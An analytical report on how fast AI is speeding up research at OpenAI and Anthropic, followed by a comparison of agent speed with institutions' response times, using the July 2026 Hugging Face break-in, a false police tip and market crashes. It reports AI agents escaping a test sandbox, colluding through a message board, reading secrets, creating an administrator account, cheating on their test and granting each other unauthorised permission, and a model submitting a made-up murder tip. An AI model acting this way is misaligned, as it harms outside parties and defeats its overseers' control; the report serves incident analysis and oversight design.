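The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company had suspended some training after a security incident in July. But OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot since 2025, and more chips allow more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI expects the pace of research to rise less than its measures of agent activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

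### How long agents run unattended

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the company's Codex users at the 99th percentile regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which takes at least 2.5 agents running nonstop. A total that large can come from a few long runs or from thousands of short ones. In the November update, researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays, or about 46 hours, so their average use was approaching the 99th-percentile level of a few months earlier.

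Anthropic found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds. Filling 60 hours would take 4,800 stretches of that length, or 86 at the 99.9th percentile of 42 minutes. Anyone who runs 60 agent-hours a day must therefore let agents work unattended for far longer than a typical Claude Code user did.

Short stretches of agent work can still add up to heavy use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who answers a question or gives a new instruction every minute can keep an agent busy all day, but has little time for anything else. Two companies whose agents run for the same amount of time may therefore save very different amounts of labour.

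People are also giving agents longer tasks. By May 2026, 25.6% of the individual Codex users whom OpenAI sampled had asked at least once for work that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The figure doesn't show how often the agents succeeded.

Token use rose in every department at OpenAI. The median researcher used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and use in the legal department rose 13-fold. The lawyers are unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work, so most of the increase probably went into new uses, longer reasoning or extra drafts.

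### A company that doubled its code changes

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

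He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters had been unusually productive before they adopted AI.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached twice its old level after about nine months. A one-month trial would have missed most of this gain. The company approached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement.

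The added pull requests were larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so the developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was larger in newer code and barely present in the oldest projects.

Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The company also paid for AI tools without limiting token use. He et al. consider the company's results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

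The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled too. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and fixes after merging did not become more common. This suggests that obvious errors did not increase, but code that works but is hard to maintain may not cause problems for years.

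Reviewers of public AI research code also check less of the work when it shows more signs of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

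### More code than releases

Merged code still has to be released before people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. With a 180% rise, each release has about 2.2 times as much coding behind it as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

Amdahl's law gives one possible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% increase in releases would mean that coding had originally taken about 36% of the time needed for a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing and coordination. Alternatively, developers may have used AI to write code that wasn't needed for a release. Extra code could also make each release better without making releases more frequent, in which case the 30% would understate the benefit.

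AI companies have the same problem when they measure their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

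METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have clear goals, so the result may not apply to work that depends on judgment.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

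In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

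Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both numbers come from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than an independent measurement would be.

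The result was higher than some forecasters had expected. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers' gain may be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts that gain at roughly tenfold. Cotra works backwards from progress to labour, and the gain grows at each step. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

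The first assumption is that progress comes from training models with more computing power and from finding better methods, which are called compute multipliers because they get more out of the same chips. Suppose progress used to be 3 units a year, with 1 from extra training compute and 2 from better methods. If progress doubles to 6 units and training compute still supplies 1, better methods must supply 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two sources had started out equal, better methods would have to supply 3 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

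Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, that gives them equal weight:

rate of finding better methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra experiment compute, doubling the speed of discovery takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much.

Finally, research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each new advance used to require twice as much combined labour and compute as one a year earlier, and the company's growth just kept up with this. If progress then runs twice as fast, the requirement doubles in six months, while ordinary growth would increase combined labour and compute only about 1.4 times. Under the same square-root formula, AI would have to double its contribution to labour within those six months, from a fivefold gain to a tenfold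 one, to keep progress at the new rate.

Cotra estimates about 10 but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12.

Cotra compares the tenfold gain to a time warp in which researchers get ten days for every day that passes outside. They would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would achieve less, because the team would duplicate some work, spend time coordinating and be unable to do successive steps at the same time. If teams of people scaled with the exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 that Ord's results imply for swarms, it would take 27 to 100 people to match one researcher who works ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring, however many people it added.

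Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that a company would be just as happy to give up its AI as to keep it, if in return its employees did four hours of work in every hour. Claiming this is much stronger than claiming a fourfold increase in code.

### How much the assumptions matter

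Leaving out the final adjustment for harder research, Cotra's calculation can be written as:

m = 1 + q × (A − 1) × (1 + r)

labour gain = m^(1/α)

Here A is how many times faster progress has become, and q is AI's share of the acceleration. r is the ratio of the progress that used to come from training compute to the progress that came from better methods, and m is how many times faster researchers must find those methods. α is the weight of labour in finding them, which is 0.5 in Cotra's version. The table uses METR's 80% for q and 0.5 for r.

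| Speed of progress | Labour gain if α = 0.7 | If α = 0.5 | If α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 times | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 12 | 59 |

All three speeds are within the range that METR considers plausible. The public evidence is therefore compatible with the tenfold figure, but also with a gain of less than twofold.

If experiments depend more on chips than on people, α is lower and the required labour gain is higher. A very high result can also be a sign that the model is wrong. For example, agents might let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If agents doubled the effective compute for experiments, the required labour gain in the middle of the table would fall from 4.8 to 2.4.

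### Was AI the cause?

The labour gain depends as much on AI's share of the acceleration (q) as on the size of the acceleration. If progress doubles and α is 0.5, lowering q from 80% to 20% reduces the labour gain from 4.8 to 1.7.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist gives a strong alternative explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Coding agents were still too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models began to improve faster in a similar way in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method.

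Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Its case that AI now sustains the faster pace depends heavily on redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether that evidence rules out a late benefit from reasoning training.

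The timing also raises doubts about whether agents doubled the rate of progress over the whole year from October 2025. Researchers can measure a model's abilities only after training it, so any help from agents appears in the index with a delay. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If Anthropic's use grew on a similar schedule, agents had little time to have such a large effect. However, Anthropic may have adopted them earlier, and one well-chosen hour of agent work can matter more than a hundred routine ones.

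Part of the increase may also have been a single jump. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos, which would bring future gains forward without speeding up later progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Putting 1.63 into the formula, with the other values unchanged, gives a labour gain of about 3.

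METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and its analysis is evidence against a jump alone. dprkay accepts that progress may now be twice as fast, but suspects that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times as fast. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one considered it the biggest factor.

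### Would a tenfold gain be visible elsewhere?

The staff's estimate of 12 is weak confirmation. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

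A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller gain. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents would need to make the remaining 60% about 1.7 times as productive to make up for the loss. A team whose members all worked ten times as fast could lose 90% of them and still get as much done. The gap between 1.7 and 10 is large, even considering that the question was hypothetical, that some respondents may have compared frontier agents with older ones rather than with no AI, and that OpenAI may benefit less than Anthropic.

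Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, The Rundown AI reports. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If this 26% took people no time and AI didn't speed up the other 74%, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A tenfold speedup would also require the other 74% to go 7.4 times as fast. That is possible if AI helps with nearly everything researchers do, but it leaves little room for meetings, decisions or waiting that AI doesn't shorten.

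In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that agents are much less reliable in real research than benchmarks suggest. Extrapolating from benchmark results gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. If agents succeed reliably only on tasks that short, people have to stay closely involved in anything longer. But researchers can still gain a lot from agents that often need help. The measured horizon would also be lower if some of the tasks were impossible for anyone.

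Better public data could narrow the range. METR (2026) explained in a July note that estimating AI's contribution to progress also requires estimates of what human research and training compute contributed. Anthropic let METR examine its data on training compute and AI use, but redacted much of the evidence that outsiders would need to repeat the calculation.

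## Comparing agents' speed with institutions' response times

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies treat agents as labour in their records. But when an agent does something harmful, it matters more whether anyone can stop it in time. To test the common claim that AI acts thousands of times faster than institutions, we need to time both agents' actions and institutions' responses.

### Two clocks

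The agents' clock runs from the first action in a sequence to the one that completes the harm, such as copying a private file. It includes every wait and failed attempt in between. The organisation's clock starts at the same moment and has three stages:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Noticing ends when someone who could respond to the event learns of it. Deciding ends when the person in charge orders a response, and acting ends when the response takes effect.

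To measure both the agents' speed and the institution's response time, an investigator needs the times of five events from the incident record: the first action, the action that completed the harm, the first warning that reached somebody, the order to respond, and the moment the agents stopped. The time of the order often isn't recorded, and the investigator then has to treat deciding and acting as one stage. If the record gives only a date, the investigator can only report a range of up to a day.

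A record also starts with the first action investigators could recover, which may not be the first that took place. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, cites 04:01 on July 9 as the first recovered command with full control of an outside machine. OpenAI's timeline has a similar entry at 11:34. The two entries may refer to different machines, but if they describe the same event, its time is uncertain by seven and a half hours.

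Comparing different stages of an agent's work and an organisation's response can produce almost any ratio. An agent takes seconds or minutes to perform a single action, and an organisation can take weeks to complete its response. Dividing the response time by the action time gives a huge number even if the agents needed a month to do any damage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table takes the end of the attack from *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* and the other events from OpenAI's technical report.

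| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on a shared server |
| May 26, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the server without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt server goes online |
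| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents get the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| July 13, 14:14 | Last recovered action against Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
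| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents' last recovered action came 5.6 days after they regained internet access, and they spent 2.4 of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about twice as long, beginning to stop the tests 11.7 days after the agents regained access. Hugging Face was quicker, detecting the break-in roughly two to five days after the first data left. This range is an estimate because *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on a Thursday, says only that the company detected the break-in "earlier this week". Hugging Face did much of the detection and analysis with its own AI.

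The roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered spanned 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. That is a modest pace for an attack whose timeline describes thousands of small decisions "executed at machine speed". Some bursts were surely much faster, and the count covers only what investigators could recover. Fortune (2026) reported in July that most of the actions failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this effort couldn't have raised their scores, because the agents were wrong about how OpenAI graded the test.

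### Would slower agents have been caught?

Even if the agents had worked at half the speed from July 8 onwards, their sequence would have taken 11.2 days and ended at 04:22 on July 19, still almost eight hours before the alert at OpenAI. Hugging Face might have cut them off sooner.

At the agents' actual speed, if OpenAI had received an alert 30 minutes after they regained internet access and had taken as long to respond as it did on July 19, it would have begun stopping the tests at about 06:10 on July 8. That is almost three days before the agents got any data out of Hugging Face. According to tbreak, OpenAI now aims to get an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity when it monitors training.

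OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet. On June 27, responders traced an alert to the test and to the agents' message board, but advised that there was no need to stop. The leaders who handled the server failure on July 5 didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

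The time to notice therefore depends on which group is considered. Measured from the first internet access on May 26, it was close to zero for the internal team, about a month for the on-call staff and 54 days for the people who stopped the tests. For most of that time, somebody at OpenAI knew part of what was happening, so faster alerts alone might not have been enough.

In its July 5 response, OpenAI had a rebuilt server online five and a half hours after opening the incident, and its tests resumed on July 7. Within about a day, the agents had reached the internet again by a different route. An organisation's response time should include all the time until the agents are contained, which may be well after the first repair.

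### The five and a half hours after the alert

Agent speed mattered more on July 19, once OpenAI had an alert. In the 5 hours 34 minutes before responders began to stop the tests, agents got much further into OpenAI's own systems.

| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 h 40 min | Agents have read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal services |
| 3 h 56 min | Agents control an underlying machine |
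| 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 5 h 31 min | An agent solves its test problem |
| 5 h 34 min | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| 12 h 52 min | OpenAI deletes the administrator account |

If the agents had progressed half as fast after the alert, they would have read the secrets by 17:23 but reached none of the later steps before 17:37. Responding two hours sooner would have had much the same effect. Slowing agents down helps much more when the organisation already knows about them than when nobody will notice them for another week.

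On July 20, roughly 12 to 36 hours after the alert, OpenAI shut down the container service, which supplies the isolated computers that its models use during training. That was fast for a decision that interrupted much of the company's research. OpenAI later restored the service with many more restrictions.

Other parts of the response took longer. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI's response time can therefore range from under six hours to ten days, depending on which action marks the end. Trial-and-error training on the newest models meant for release stopped for two weeks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the largest planned training runs were still on hold.

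Stopping one activity can also shift work elsewhere. On August 7, OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, while that used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, so the total hardly fell.

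### How one incident gives ratios from 0.1 to 4,100

The times above can make OpenAI look faster than its agents or thousands of times slower.

| Organisation's time | Agents' time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to first stop: 5.6 hours | Whole period inside Hugging Face: 57.6 hours | 0.1 |
| First data from Hugging Face to first stop: 205 hours | Whole period inside Hugging Face: 57.6 hours | 3.6 |
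| First data from Hugging Face to first stop: 205 hours | One step on July 11: 3 minutes | 4,100 |

Only the ratio of 3.6 uses two times that start at the same event and run to completion. The ratio of 0.1 omits the eight days before the alert, and the ratio of 4,100 compares a complete response with a single step. Even the 3.6 combines two different chains of events, because other agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert. Without that activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, or might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

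### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a police site for tips from the public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the later dates.

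| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 8 | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report | 83 |

The police heard about the tip after 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice it and another nine to report it. Those nine days included deciding to tell the police and any earlier steps, such as checking what had happened. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

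If the model needed ten minutes to find and fill in the form, Anthropic took about 10,000 times as long to notice. If it needed an hour, the ratio is about 1,700. Both ratios are large because nobody was looking. We can't learn much about the model from either one, since a person typing the same false tip by hand would also have taken minutes.

The police were much better protected than these dates suggest, because a routine spam filter had prevented most of the harm. When they searched the website's records in October, they found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached the centre that vets tips. The filter worked even though the police didn't know that an AI was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic still turned off internet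 access for Claude in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

Anthropic took even longer to notice another incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found out in August. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 records of test runs for similar incidents, but that search missed a set of runs with internet access. A wider search covered 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. This search found no further incidents of similar severity. AI can evidently read records very quickly, but an organisation still has to identify which ones to search.

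### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated systems were acting faster than the people in charge of them could respond long before there were AI agents. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new software to route customers' orders to stock exchanges. One of its eight servers still had old code, which kept sending orders after it should have stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order against the firm.

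While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

The firm could have noticed the error before the first bad trade. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, employees tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which made those servers send faulty orders too.

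At Knight, speed and response time mattered equally, because the loss kept growing:

loss = loss per minute × minutes until somebody stops the system

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute over the 45 minutes. The total loss would have been about half as large if the system had traded half as fast or the firm had responded in half the time. An automatic limit that stopped trading after one minute might have kept the loss near $10 million.

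The false police tip was different because the model had done its part in any harm once it pressed "submit". Finding the tip after one day instead of 72 would have spared the police some uncertainty, but couldn't have prevented the submission. Before using the ratio between an agent's working time and an institution's response time to predict harm, we therefore need to know whether the harm grows with time, happens all at once or requires a long sequence of steps.

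### The Flash Crash's five seconds

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint account published that September, the SEC and the regulator of US futures markets said that a large investor had started a program at 14:32 New York time to sell 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Other automated traders bought and quickly resold many of them. Between 14:41 and 14:45:27, the contract's price fell by more than 5%.

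At 14:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The regulators found that selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared during the pause. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but nobody at the exchange could have decided to pause trading as quickly.

That day, the exchange needed no time to decide because people had already written the rule for when to pause and for how long. The software only had to detect that the conditions applied. An automatic response lets people do the slow work of deliberating before anything goes wrong, but it covers only the situations its designers expected.

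Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling after the futures had steadied. Investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades. On June 10, the SEC approved automatic pauses for individual shares. The financial system's response to the crash thus took five seconds for the futures pause, several hours for the agreement to cancel trades and 35 days for the approval of the new pauses.

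### What reporting deadlines measure

The slowest institutional response times that people cite are often legal deadlines. Most of these limit how long a company may take to report an incident but set no time limit for stopping it. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems. An EU code of practice that makers of general-purpose models can choose to sign sets a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models. For comparison, the table also includes the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the SEC's rule for companies listed on US stock markets.

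| Rule | Event | Deadline | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days | Becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | Becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of it |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach involving a model | 5 days | Becomes aware of the model's involvement |
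| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers it |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovers it |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | 72 hours | Becomes aware of it |
| SEC rule | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days | Decides that it is material |

These deadlines are upper limits. The AI Act requires providers to report as soon as they establish a link between their system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it lets them send an incomplete report first. The 15 days are therefore not the government's response time, since companies can report sooner and the authorities still have to decide what to do after they receive the report.

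A deadline that starts at discovery also excludes the time discovery took. The police tip probably falls outside these AI laws, but if a 15-day rule had applied, the tip would have been due by October 13. Anthropic told the police on October 7, so the 81-day delay would have been legal.

For OpenAI, the answer would depend on what counts as awareness. The company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident two days after the alert on July 19. If a court decided that OpenAI had been aware since its internal team saw the disallowed internet access in late May, the delay would be about eight weeks. The incident also might not qualify under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers certain cases of death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

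Shorter reporting deadlines can speed up warnings to others, which helps when the same agents or weakness might affect more companies. But a company that monitors its agents poorly will discover fewer incidents and have fewer deadlines to meet. To shorten the time companies take to notice incidents, a law has to require monitoring as well as reporting. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use.

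### 1,000 agents for 15 days

Suppose 1,000 agents run around the clock throughout a 15-day reporting deadline:

1,000 agents × 15 days × 24 hours / 8 hours = 45,000 agent-workdays

This would cost about $8.3 million at the $23 per agent-hour estimated from developers' logs. A thousand people, who take nights and weekends off, would work at most 11,000 workdays in the same period.

Agents can therefore do a large amount of work before a report is due. If they had also gone unnoticed for 72 days, as the police tip did, they would have logged another 216,000 agent-workdays before the time limit for reporting began, and most of the total would have come from that delay.

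But run time doesn't measure how much the agents achieved, and the calculation assumes that the company lets them run until it files the report. If it stopped them an hour after discovery and reported on day 15, they would run for only 125 agent-workdays.

Harm doesn't have to grow in proportion to the amount of agent work either. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the unapproved message exchange from July 7 to 13. They logged at most about 25,000 agent-workdays, the total if all of them had run throughout those seven days. They copied four private code repositories and some other internal data from Hugging Face, along with many credentials. That is serious, but far less than 25,000 days of work might suggest. In contrast, the police tip took one model a tiny fraction of an agent-workday and could have misled a murder investigation.

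Estimating harm would require multiplying the number of successful harmful actions by the damage from each, then adjusting for actions that repeat damage already done. For example, a thousand fraudulent payments can do a thousand times the damage of one, but stealing the same file a thousand times does little more damage than stealing it once.

### Waiting for banks, builders and other people

Agents' sequences also slow down when they depend on institutions. Suppose an agent writes a fraudulent loan application in 6 minutes, and the bank takes three days to approve it and another day to pay out. The whole sequence takes four days and 6 minutes. An agent 100 times faster would get the money less than 6 minutes sooner. The bank could also notice the fraud during its three days of checking.

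The same is true of anything that needs construction, deliveries or laboratory work. An agent can order parts for a machine in seconds, but the supplier still has to make and ship them. If a harmful plan depends on ten such steps, a person could ask questions at each one. A plan that takes place entirely on computers has fewer of these delays, which is one reason the Hugging Face incident took days instead of months.

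Agents sometimes wait for one another too. OpenAI reports that during the Hugging Face incident, an agent paused because it doubted whether an action was authorised, until another agent gave it permission and a six-minute deadline. This took far less time than a meeting of managers would, but the second agent had no authority to give permission. Comparisons of decision times should account for the time human organisations spend checking that whoever approves an action has the authority to do so.

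### Responses that take seconds, or one person

Institutions can also respond faster than agents act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that monitors for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, all before the action can run.

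The attempts are hard to recognise. A classifier that blocks too little lets an incident continue, but blocking too much interrupts ordinary work until people are tempted to turn the classifier off. Knight's faulty software would have stayed off once somebody switched it off, whereas agents can try another route, as OpenAI's did after the repairs of July 5 and 6. The organisation therefore has to check that they haven't found a way around the block.

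A response that needs only one person can be almost as quick. On June 27, the on-call staff were looking at the right test, and different advice from them might have prevented everything that followed in July. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviour must be escalated and who may pause or end the work. These changes would speed up decisions without new technology.

OpenAI has also called for safeguards that work as fast as the agents do. Such safeguards would have helped on July 19, when agents gained control of a machine and an administrator account within five hours of an alert. But people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May and June, weeks before the break-in, and passing them on within a few days would have been fast enough.
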